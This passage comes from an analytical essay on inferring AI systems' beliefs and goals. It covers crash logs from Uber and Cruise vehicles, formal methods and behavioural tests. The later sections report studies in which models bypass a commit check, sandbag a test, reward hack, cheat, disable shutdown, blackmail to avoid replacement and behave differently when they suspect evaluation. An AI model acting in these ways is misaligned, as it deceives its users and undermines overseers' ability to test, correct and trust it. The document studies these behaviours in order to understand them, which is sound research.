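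These properties all concern the robot's beliefs, and none implies that the robot will find anyone. To prove that it will, Dennis and colleagues must also assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in that person's square, that it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and that the person does not move. The proof fails without the last assumption because the person could keep moving out of the robot's way.

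The assumption about position is easy to overlook. In the published code, the robot records that it is in the next square just before it commands its motors to go there. A robot with a jammed wheel would record visiting every square without moving and conclude that the area was empty, all the while satisfying the property about leaving.

Now suppose a neural network supplies the belief that the square contains a person. In this invented example, tests have shown that the network recognises 98% of buried people and wrongly reports a person in 1% of empty squares. The person is equally likely to be in any square, the robot looks once at each, and the errors are independent. If the robot has to pass through *k* empty squares first, it finds the person with probability 0.99^*k* × 0.98, because it must avoid false alarms on the way and then recognise the person. Averaging over the person's possible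 positions gives these results.

| | 9 squares | 100 squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves only when it believes it has found the person or the area is empty (proved) | 100% | 100% |
| Finds the person | 94.2% | 62.1% |
| Stops early because of a false alarm | 3.9% | 36.6% |
| Reaches the person and does not recognise them | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The network is equally accurate and the proof holds in both columns. But a 1% error rate that seems tolerable on a small site ruins more than a third of the searches on a large one, because a larger search has many more chances for a false alarm.

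The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot here. If it holds, having the robot look again at every apparent sighting would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01% of empty squares. But if a warm pipe looks like a person from every angle, a second look won't remove the false alarm. A tester therefore has to measure how a network's mistakes cluster as well as how often they occur.

Dennis and colleagues saw this gap. They wanted to prove how often the agent will avoid ending up in a state it believes is bad, given how often its sensors are right and how often its actions succeed (98% for each, in their example). They had begun linking their tool to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. Such a theorem would still depend on where the 98% came from, because a network's error rate on test images may not hold in different light or rubble.

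The proof still helps an investigator, because it rules out the possibility that the system left without a belief that justified leaving. Every failed search in the table resulted from a false belief, so the investigator can go straight to the sensors, the motors and the person's movements. For systems without such proofs, investigators need another way to tell whether a failure came from the system's beliefs or its decisions, and a log of what the system perceived can sometimes provide one.

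### The Uber crash in Tempe

Sparrow and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They suggested that the car might have misidentified the pedestrian, misjudged her position, wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way, or left the hazard to the safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, later obtained from Uber the car's record of what it had perceived and published the main entries in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

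The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected objects mainly with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path. The prediction depended on where objects of that class usually go and on the object's *tracking history* (its earlier positions).

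| Seconds before impact | What the car took the pedestrian to be | Where it expected her to go | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into its path | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (static) | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to its left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane | Drove on |
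| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in its lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into its own lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In its own lane | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. For much of the time it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, which a car should also avoid hitting, so it did not simply dismiss her as something like a plastic bag. Labeling her "other" came closer to that, because the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

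Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car had the pedestrian's position wrong. It tracked her until the crash, and 1.5 seconds before impact it correctly placed her partly in its lane. Its plan to steer around her is good evidence that it was acting on this belief.

The car wrongly predicted that the woman would stay put or travel along the next lane. It never made the error that Sparrow and colleagues had suggested, which was to predict that she would cross and be clear in time. The NTSB traces the wrong predictions to a design decision. Whenever the car changed an object's label, it discarded the tracking history, so it repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds as a new object that had never moved. In the terms Sparrow and colleagues use, the world model was incomplete as well as incorrect.

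Keeping the history might not have been enough. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the car predicted that she would follow the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The software could have predicted from her observed movement that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had classed her as a pedestrian continuously, so the error in perception caused the error in prediction.

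The explanation about the safety driver is also correct, for the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they made the car suppress braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. This gave the car time to verify the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the second began. After the second ended, the car still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

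This last decision mattered, even though the system formed its belief so late. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at its permitted maximum from the moment it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, it would have hit her at a little under 20 mph. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the actual speed would have been higher than that, but still below 39 mph.

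Perception, prediction and selection therefore all contributed. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision as well as to avoid one. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is some evidence that the earlier false beliefs were the software's main fault, but the claim comes from Uber and reflects all the changes together.

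The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The agency listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. A finding about what a car believed is one part of an accident investigation and does not decide who or what was responsible.

Uber supplied the log, so it needed checking too. The NTSB compared its record of the car's motion with data from Volvo's separate control modules, and the two matched. But Volvo's modules could not confirm the labels and predicted paths, which only Uber's system had produced. The agency could compare those with video of what was actually on the road, but it relied on Uber's own record to establish what the system had identified there.

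### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

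| Seconds from impact | What was happening | What the taxi took to be happening | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The other car was heading for the pedestrian | It predicted paths that could collide, but did not consider a collision | Kept accelerating |
| −0.78 | She entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead | It was tracking her only intermittently | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | She was directly in front | Something was occupying the road | Commanded braking and steering |
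| 0 | She hit the front bumper | Something had hit its side | Came to a stop within two seconds |
| 1.83 | She was underneath it | It had been in a side impact | Pulled forward to get out of traffic |
| 5.8 | Her legs were obstructing a wheel | A wheel was slipping | Slowed to a stop, at 8.8 seconds |

Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a side impact, but it is about the worst thing a car can do if a pedestrian is under it. The taxi's manoeuvre suited its belief that there had been a side impact, so a tester who examined only the step from belief to action would have found no departure from the design. Exponent likewise found no hardware or software failure.

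Another false belief contributed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Koopman also reports that a mapping error contributed to its decision to move. Correcting either belief might have kept the taxi still.

A month later, Cruise filed a recall notice for 950 vehicles that described the same fault. According to the notice, as quoted by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the collision detection subsystem may make the car try to pull over when it should stay where it is, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground.

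Koopman argues that the decision was also at fault. The taxi had recently been tracking a pedestrian right beside it, she had been hit and had disappeared from its tracking, and the taxi had just collided with something. It moved again after about a twentieth of a second, and he thinks it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission first.

He seems to be right, by the same arithmetic used earlier for the van. If an unharmed pedestrian is worth 100 points and a delay loses one, the taxi should stay still whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that somebody is underneath. Classifying the collision as probably a side impact was therefore not enough to justify moving. The taxi needed to be nearly certain that nobody was there, but its design let it move without that certainty.

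Accounts of what the taxi perceived appear to conflict, mostly because whether it detected the pedestrian depends on the moment considered. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) relays Exponent's finding that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. Koopman, working from the same investigation, says the car behaved as though it had forgotten her. The taxi began tracking her 38 seconds before impact, dropped the track 2 seconds before impact, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact.

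The entry at −4.8 seconds shows a fault in reasoning more clearly than anything in the Uber log. The taxi had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not infer one. Better sensors would not have helped, because the taxi already had the information it needed.

A few seconds earlier, the pedestrian had crossed the taxi's lane. The taxi predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived, and she was. During those 2.6 seconds it more than doubled its speed. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down. So the taxi's belief was true but its choice was still questionable, the reverse of what happened after the impact.

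The taxi's final stop resembles that of the lucky robot, which stopped at the kerb because of a shadow. The taxi could have dragged the pedestrian as far as 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because it detected a wheel slipping. It never recognised that a person was causing the slip, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. An investigator would need both the camera footage and the list of tracked objects to establish that the taxi received evidence of the pedestrian but did not form a belief that she was there. From the footage alone, they might assume that the taxi knew about her, and from the list alone, that she was out of sight.

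Outsiders also depend on the company to show them these records. California's regulator said it suspended Cruise's permit partly because Cruise had not disclosed that the taxi moved again after the impact. Cruise (2024) later filed the law firm's report, which found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody pointed out the dragging.

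### When there is no such log

Both investigations relied on labels such as "bicycle" and "static" that the cars' components passed from one to the next. Engineers had built separate components to detect objects, predict paths and plan the driving. The planner required the labels as input, so they were available for investigators to read.

Suppose instead that the car in Tempe had used a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. Its recorder could have kept the images, the commands and the network's activations. Investigators would have known that the car drove on for several seconds and braked too late, but they could not have read from these records whether it took the pedestrian for a bicycle, expected her to stand still, or recognised her and responded too weakly. They could not have ruled out any of the explanations that Sparrow and colleagues listed.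 They also would not have found the rule that discarded her tracking history, because such a network has no written rule of this kind, even if it has learned to behave as though it did.

Engineers could train the network to produce a second output that names the objects around the car, and record that output. The record would look much like Uber's but would be weaker evidence. Uber's planner received the label and the predicted path, so an error in either could change how the car drove. In the single network, the part that names objects and the part that steers may use different information. The network could output "pedestrian" while the steering responded to something else, so investigators would have to show that the two were connected before treating the output as a record of what the car believed when it chose its course.

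The same limit applies to learned components in cars whose software has separate stages. The NTSB's table shows when the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back, but not what in the lidar data caused the change. A learned model in the Cruise taxi predicted that the pedestrian would clear its lane, and the published timeline records that prediction without the reasons for it. The log shows what one component passed to the next, but anything a network computed before that is somewhere in its activations.

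## Changing the situation and watching whether the action changes

If a system keeps no readable record of what it perceived, an investigator can still change its situation and see whether it acts differently. Suppose a cleaning robot passes the same office every night without going in. It may want to clean the office but think the door is locked, or it may know the door is unlocked and not consider the office worth the battery power. Watching for another month would not show which explanation is right, since the robot would pass the door in either case, but taking down the "locked" sign might.

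### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is worse than the cleaning robot example suggests. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. They then ask whether an observer who knows the agent's entire *policy*, meaning what it would do in every situation, can work out the reward function from it.

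In the simplest case, entering the office scores −1 and passing it scores 0, so a robot that always picks the highest-scoring action passes the office. If the signs are reversed, so that entering scores +1, a robot that always picks the lowest-scoring action also passes it. A perfect maximiser of a reward and a perfect minimiser of its negative act alike in every situation, although only the maximiser gets what it wants.

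Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and simply output the policy. Cleaning that office might carry the robot's highest reward, even if its planner makes it pass doors. More tests of the same kind can't help, because this argument assumes the observer already knows how every such test would turn out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what an agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, and they argue that in any reasonable programming language some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. One is that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. Another is that it always wants to do exactly what it is doing. Both add only a few lines to a description of the policy.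 A sensible account of a person has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer, though they argue for this last step without proving it. Simplicity also fails to separate the maximiser from the minimiser, because their descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs.

An observer therefore has to add assumptions about how the agent turns goals into actions. A common one is that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that it picks better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. This works when the mistakes are random, but if they are systematic, the observer will misread them as goals and conclude, for example, that someone who forgets every dentist's appointment wants to miss them.

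For a machine, some of these assumptions can come from how engineers built it. If they trained the cleaning robot by rewarding clean floors, the minimiser, which skilfully does whatever it likes least, is implausible because training would have weeded it out. The training history is good evidence on this point from outside the robot's behaviour. It is weaker evidence of what the robot does want, since training can reward something other than what the engineers intended.

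### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) distinguish three inferences. Planning derives actions from a world model and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference that Armstrong and Mindermann criticize, derives the goal from actions and a world model. Richens and colleagues add the third, which derives the world model from actions and a goal. They prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that a tester can extract this model from the agent's choices without seeing its activations.

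A tester can estimate how likely an agent thinks an outcome is by giving it goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose that a robot's command to climb a wet ramp sometimes fails. The tester asks for ten attempts and lets the robot bet beforehand that at most six will succeed or that at least seven will. A robot that is good at winning such bets will pick the more likely side. The tester then moves the cut-off and notes where the robot changes sides, which shows roughly how often the robot expects the command to work.

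The theorem also limits how wrong the extracted model can be. Let *P* be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and *P̂* the extracted estimate. Let *n* be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and *δ* its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If the ramp command works half the time and *δ* is 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for *n* = 11 and 7.5 points for *n* = 101. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the limit at *n* = 101 is 1.5 points. The agent could therefore treat such an event as impossible and still be within the theorem's limit, which is a problem for a tester worried about rare hazards.

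The proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that its rules never change, so it doesn't cover an environment like a city street. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at goals one step away while its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities.

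The extraction was tested on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Richens and colleagues assume that the tester knows the agent's goal and that the agent is competent at achieving it, which excludes the minimiser from the start. The theorem does not establish that the agent uses its model to plan. It recovers what a competent agent must have got right, whereas someone investigating an accident is usually looking for something the system got wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for that purpose, in which the tester assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model of the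 world, right or wrong. The same procedure then returns that model, false beliefs included, but the investigator needs a reason to believe the assumption.

### Designing the change

A tester without a complete theory of the agent can still compare a few proposed explanations. Suppose the office door is shut but unlocked, with an old sign on it that reads "locked". The tester can change the fact that matters by propping the door open, change only the evidence by taking down the sign and leaving the door shut, or change only the stakes by making the office much dirtier.

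| Possible explanation | Door propped open | Sign taken down | Office much dirtier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to clean the office, believes the sign | Goes in | Goes in | Passes |
| Wants to clean the office, remembers the door as locked last month | Goes in | Passes | Passes |
| Knows the door is unlocked, does not think the office worth the battery power | Passes | Passes | Goes in |
| Follows a fixed route and ignores the door | Passes | Passes | Passes |

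Each explanation predicts a different row, so the three changes together can tell them apart. None of the changes could do so alone.

The tester should fill in the table before running any tests, because a prediction written down in advance can turn out to be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that, after the event, the tester can always find a belief and a goal that fit whatever the robot did.

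As with GPT-4 and the C-4 instructions, a change can alter more than the tester intended. An open door saves the robot the effort of pushing, which might be enough to make it go in even if it knew all along that the door was unlocked. If the robot passes every time, it may be following a fixed route, or it may not have noticed the changes, just as the van might not have recognised the barrier. The tester can check whether the robot noticed by finding some other behaviour that depends on the change. Such tests can also go wrong if the system notices it is being tested.

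### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard historical example is the CoinRun agent, which was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. On those levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave identically, so no score could have separated them. Moving the coin did separate them, because the agent still ran to the end of the level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the case to illustrate *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training and so acquires an unintended goal. This is the usual reading and probably the most useful one, but the agent might also have wanted the coin and believed that coins are always at the end, whatever was on the screen. Or it might have been unable to recognise a coin anywhere else. Agents trained with coins in many places did learn to recognise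 one in mid-level, but that doesn't show that this agent had.

A tester could try to separate these readings by letting the game continue after the agent reaches the end and finds no coin. An agent that wanted the coin and had expected it there should start searching, and one that wanted to be at the end should stay. But an agent that stays may still have wanted the coin and never learned to search, since nothing in training required it. Which reading is correct matters a good deal for predicting what the agent will do in a new game, but hardly matters for repairing it, because varying the coin's position in training would address all of these faults.

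### Two formal methods

Some computer scientists have tried to make this kind of testing exact. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, put a number on the evidence that an agent meant to bring about an event, such as a collision. They model the situation as a set of states, with probabilities for where each action leads. Software then computes the highest probability of the event that any way of acting could produce, the lowest, and the probability under the agent's actual policy. The gap between the highest and the lowest is the *scope of agency*, or how much the agent could do about the event. The evidence of intention depends on how far up that gap the agent's own policy lies:

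(*P*actual − *P*lowest) / (*P*highest − *P*lowest).

Suppose a van on a dry road could have made hitting a pedestrian anywhere from 5% to 85% likely, depending on how it drove, and its actual policy made it 75% likely. The scope of agency is 80 points and the quotient is (75 − 5)/80, or about 88%, so the van drove almost as if it were trying to hit someone. On sheet ice the range might be 70% to 80%, with the van at 79%. The quotient is then 90%, but the van had so little influence that this is almost no evidence of intent. The method therefore requires both numbers to be high. It also generates and analyses variations on the original scenario, which increases confidence in the result.

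A high quotient can still mislead, because a van that never saw the pedestrian and accelerated to save time might drive very much like one that was aiming at them. To help tell these apart, the tester can move the pedestrian two metres to the left. A van that is aiming at people should change course towards them. An unaware van should keep its course, but so would a van that saw the pedestrian and did not care, so the tester would still not know whether a van that kept its course had acted knowingly.

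Judson and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, modeled *"Put the Car on the Stand"* on cross-examination in court. An investigator asks what a decision program did and what it would have done in other circumstances, choosing each question based on the last answer. The software first translates the program's code into a logical formula that relates its inputs to its output, a step called *symbolic execution*. It then passes the formula and the question to a *solver*, a program that either finds a case that satisfies a set of logical conditions or proves that there is none.

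For the van, the investigator might ask whether there is any pedestrian position within ten metres at which it would have braked. The solver would return such a position or prove that none exists. This is much stronger than trying a thousand positions, because it covers every position in the range. The method resembles the model checking that Dennis and colleagues applied to their search robot, but an investigator can use it after an accident, and it needs the program's code but not labelled beliefs. For a large neural network, the formula quickly becomes too big for a solver to handle, so the method suits hand-written code and small learned models.

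### Model forensics

Researchers who study language-model agents have mostly had to work without proofs. *Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a procedure for investigating why a model did something worrying. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, which they treat as a rich source of hypotheses about what might be driving the behaviour, but not necessarily as an honest account. They then test the hypotheses, mainly by changing the model's environment. Because nobody has ground truth about why a model acted, they rely on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

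The researchers practised on six simulated settings in which models misbehave while working through a task with tools. These include a coding job that tempts the model to cut corners, and a maths test on which some models deliberately do badly. The test's documentation described what would happen to a model that scored too well. According to the companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, DeepSeek R1 often took this passage as an instruction to underperform, though it could also give a model a motive to hide its ability. The paper also finds that *reward hacking*, in which a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the task, is strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones.

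In the most fully described case, a coding job, the investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve type checking in a code library. (A type checker finds places where a program uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number.) Kimi had to make the checker run automatically before every commit, the step that saves changes to the project, then add a small marker file and commit it. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could fix all the errors or, against its instructions, bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", along with claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

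The investigators first asked whether Kimi was avoiding work or had misunderstood the job.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi is avoiding effort | With fewer errors to fix, it goes round the check less often | Confirmed, with a smooth decline |
| Kimi mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes says to leave them | It never did |
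| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss it | Not observed |

The result on the number of errors is not decisive by itself, because a model that thought a small clean-up was part of its job but a huge one was not would produce the same decline. This is why the third-person question matters, though it is not conclusive either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the evidence in replayed runs and found that a model's statements changed while its action did not. Still, the two results support each other, and "Kimi was avoiding work" explains both better than "Kimi was confused".

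If the remaining hypothesis is true, the workaround was misalignment and not a mistake. To test this, the investigators let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If Kimi had been trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen the narrower review more often after a workaround than after honestly fixing every error, but it didn't.

The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they warn that they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have realised that the choice of review was a test, found the choice confusing, or been unwilling to cover up its work for some other reason. The test also doesn't fully match the hypothesis, because someone can cut a corner knowing that the boss would object and not bother to hide it. The absence of a cover-up is therefore stronger evidence against a scheming model than against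 a model that knew and did not care.

A behaviour this infrequent also takes many runs to study. At a 13% rate, ten runs will contain no workaround about a quarter of the time even if the tester's change has no effect, so a tester who stops at ten could easily report that the change fixed the problem when it didn't. With 25 runs, the chance of seeing no workaround falls to about 3%.

### What did the change change?

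*Why did my model do that*, an earlier set of investigations by the same team, discusses more openly how hard it is to interpret these edits. In one investigation, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. In the company's documents, it found a legal review that said the main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email.

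Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane cut the rate to 0%, so the material was the trigger. But the model could have been responding to the material's cruelty, its illegality, or the risk that investors would lose money. Taking out the ethical content alone cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the investigators removed several factors together.

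Some of these factors had no visible effect when changed alone. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original setting, but it lowered the rate once other motives were gone. Testing one motive at a time can miss such effects, as with Louis's bomb.

The investigators also changed who would receive the email. The model raised its concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to a landlord. If it had simply wanted someone to stop the surveillance, the rate for the regulator should have been among the highest. The team infers that the recipient's financial stake in the company matters. That is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes the kind of email being written, and the model may have learned from its training text that people tell a board things they don't tell a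 landlord.

Changing what is at stake can alter a model's behavior when instructions fail to. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, often cheated egregiously at puzzles and was very hard to stop by telling it not to. When the investigators had it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. It seems the model could refrain, and did so when there was a person to cheat, though a test that used only instructions would have made it look unable to stop.

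### Shutdown and blackmail, re-examined

In one of the best-known examples of apparent self-preservation, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to confusion about priorities, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority.

A model that valued its own survival above everything should have carried on despite the clarification, so this is strong evidence against that hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against the milder hypothesis that the model has some inclination to avoid shutdown and also a strong inclination to obey clear orders. The clarification was meant to remove a confusion, but it also gave the model a firmer command, which a model with both inclinations would obey.

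This is a general problem for exonerations, because a tester who adds enough instructions can make almost any bad behaviour go away, including behaviour with a bad motive. The more convincing edits remove the source of the confusion without telling the model what to do. Here, that would mean deleting the part of the prompt that made the maths seem compulsory and leaving the shutdown instruction unchanged. The result is also more convincing if the tester chose the edit beforehand, instead of trying many and reporting the one that worked.

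A case of apparent reward hacking is similarly ambiguous. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the test software required it to write down, after each turn, whether it was at risk of doing this. The post takes this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement. But the requirement also hints that somebody is checking, and a model that knew it was cheating might have stopped for that reason.

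In the other well-known example, models facing deletion or replacement blackmailed a human to prevent it. The prompt had asked the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to go on pursuing its goals. Hopman and colleagues removed this one instruction, and the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it went on to blackmail. (The developer, Anthropic, has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.)

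Most of the blackmail therefore depended on a sentence that did not mention blackmail, so the headline figure of 86% is weak evidence of how the model would behave without that sentence. The sentence's effect on the model is less clear. It may have given the model a goal by implying that it ought to protect its ability to continue, or it may have changed the model's beliefs by prompting it to connect facts about the threat and the leverage that it would otherwise have overlooked. The first explanation is fairly reassuring. The second is less so, because it means the model was already willing to blackmail and had only failed to notice the opportunity. A tester could replace the sentence with a plain statement of the relevant facts that does not mention goals. If the blackmail returned, the second explanation would be more likely.

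The remaining 18% needs explaining too, and a single rate does not say what kind of model produced it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split such rates into two parts:

rate of harm = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

An 18% rate of harm could come from a model that always faces the choice and usually refuses, or from one that reaches the choice in only a fifth of its runs and then does harm nine times out of ten. The second model would become far more dangerous if it got better at reaching the choice. In one set of simulated office environments, where the model had to discover the conflict by reading a mailbox, low rates of harm mostly reflected runs that never reached a decision.

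Jaipersaud and Creager also varied the stakes systematically. They had the model compare goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and harms by how severe they were, and used its answers to place the goals on one scale and the harms on another. They then paired goals with harms and asked the model to choose between committing the harm and losing the goal. Added together, the two scales explained more than half of the variation in choices on pairs held back from the analysis. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm and a worse harm pushed it towards refusal, much as one would expect if it was weighing one against the other. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is small and old by 2026 standards. But if a model trades off goals against harms in this way, a tester can predict what it will do when the stakes are higher than in any test so far, which no single rate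 makes possible.

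## When the system recognises that it is being tested

Changing a situation to see how a system responds only works if the system believes the new situation is real. Kimi may have left its workaround open to review because it suspected a trap. If so, we can learn little from that choice about what it would do in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real work.

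Whether the system thinks it is being tested is partly another belief to measure, and it can determine what an action amounted to. An agent that deletes real customer records because it thinks they are part of an exercise has made a mistake, much as some agents did in 2026 when they took the real internet for a simulation. It is also unusually easy to establish whether this belief is true, because the tester knows whether the system is being tested.

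But the same belief undermines any staged test, since a model that sees through the staging shows only how it behaves in exercises. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is being tested, and let *h* be its rate of harmful behaviour under each belief. The tester measures

*h*measured = *q* × *h*test + (1 − *q*) × *h*real,

and usually wants to know *h*real. Suppose a test finds harm in 2% of runs. If the model saw through 90% of them and behaved perfectly in those, it did harm in 20% of the runs that it took to be real. If it saw through all of them, the test contains no direct information about *h*real.

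### Asking, counting remarks and reading activations

The simplest way to estimate *q* is to ask the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The researchers then asked the models about transcripts in two ways. In the first, taken from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), they loaded a finished transcript into the model's context and asked whether it came from a test. In the second, they showed the model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test.

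Both methods measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it had noticed the test while working. Being asked makes the model suspect a test, and the paired version makes the test easier to recognise by giving the model a comparison it would not have had during the work. The model could also lie in its answer.

Counting a model's unprompted remarks about testing avoids suggesting the idea to it. Souly and colleagues had another language model search the transcripts for any mention of testing, and people checked what it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without a chain of thought and 36.3% with one. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

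These counts can be wrong in either direction. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. The Claude models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so mentioning a test does not always show that a model believed it was in one. The testing software could also rewind a conversation and try again when the model grew suspicious, so the count depends on whether it includes the abandoned attempts.

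A third method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models, using pairs of prompts that described the model as talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They checked whether the probes could separate real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. Every model's probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the probes may be picking up differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and users' messages.

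The prompts that a probe rated as most test-like were also not reliably the ones that drew a remark. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion. The correlation between probe ratings and remarks never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations correlated with the remarks at least as strongly. The two methods can therefore give different values of *q* for the same runs. Neither is enough to establish what the model believed in the sense used here, which includes acting on the belief.

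A model does seem able to suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an expense audit given to an early version of the model in a prompt that didn't mention grading. In its visible reasoning, the model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice, and planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates activations into words produced "the grader likely won't care". The model reported the double-counted total without the note.

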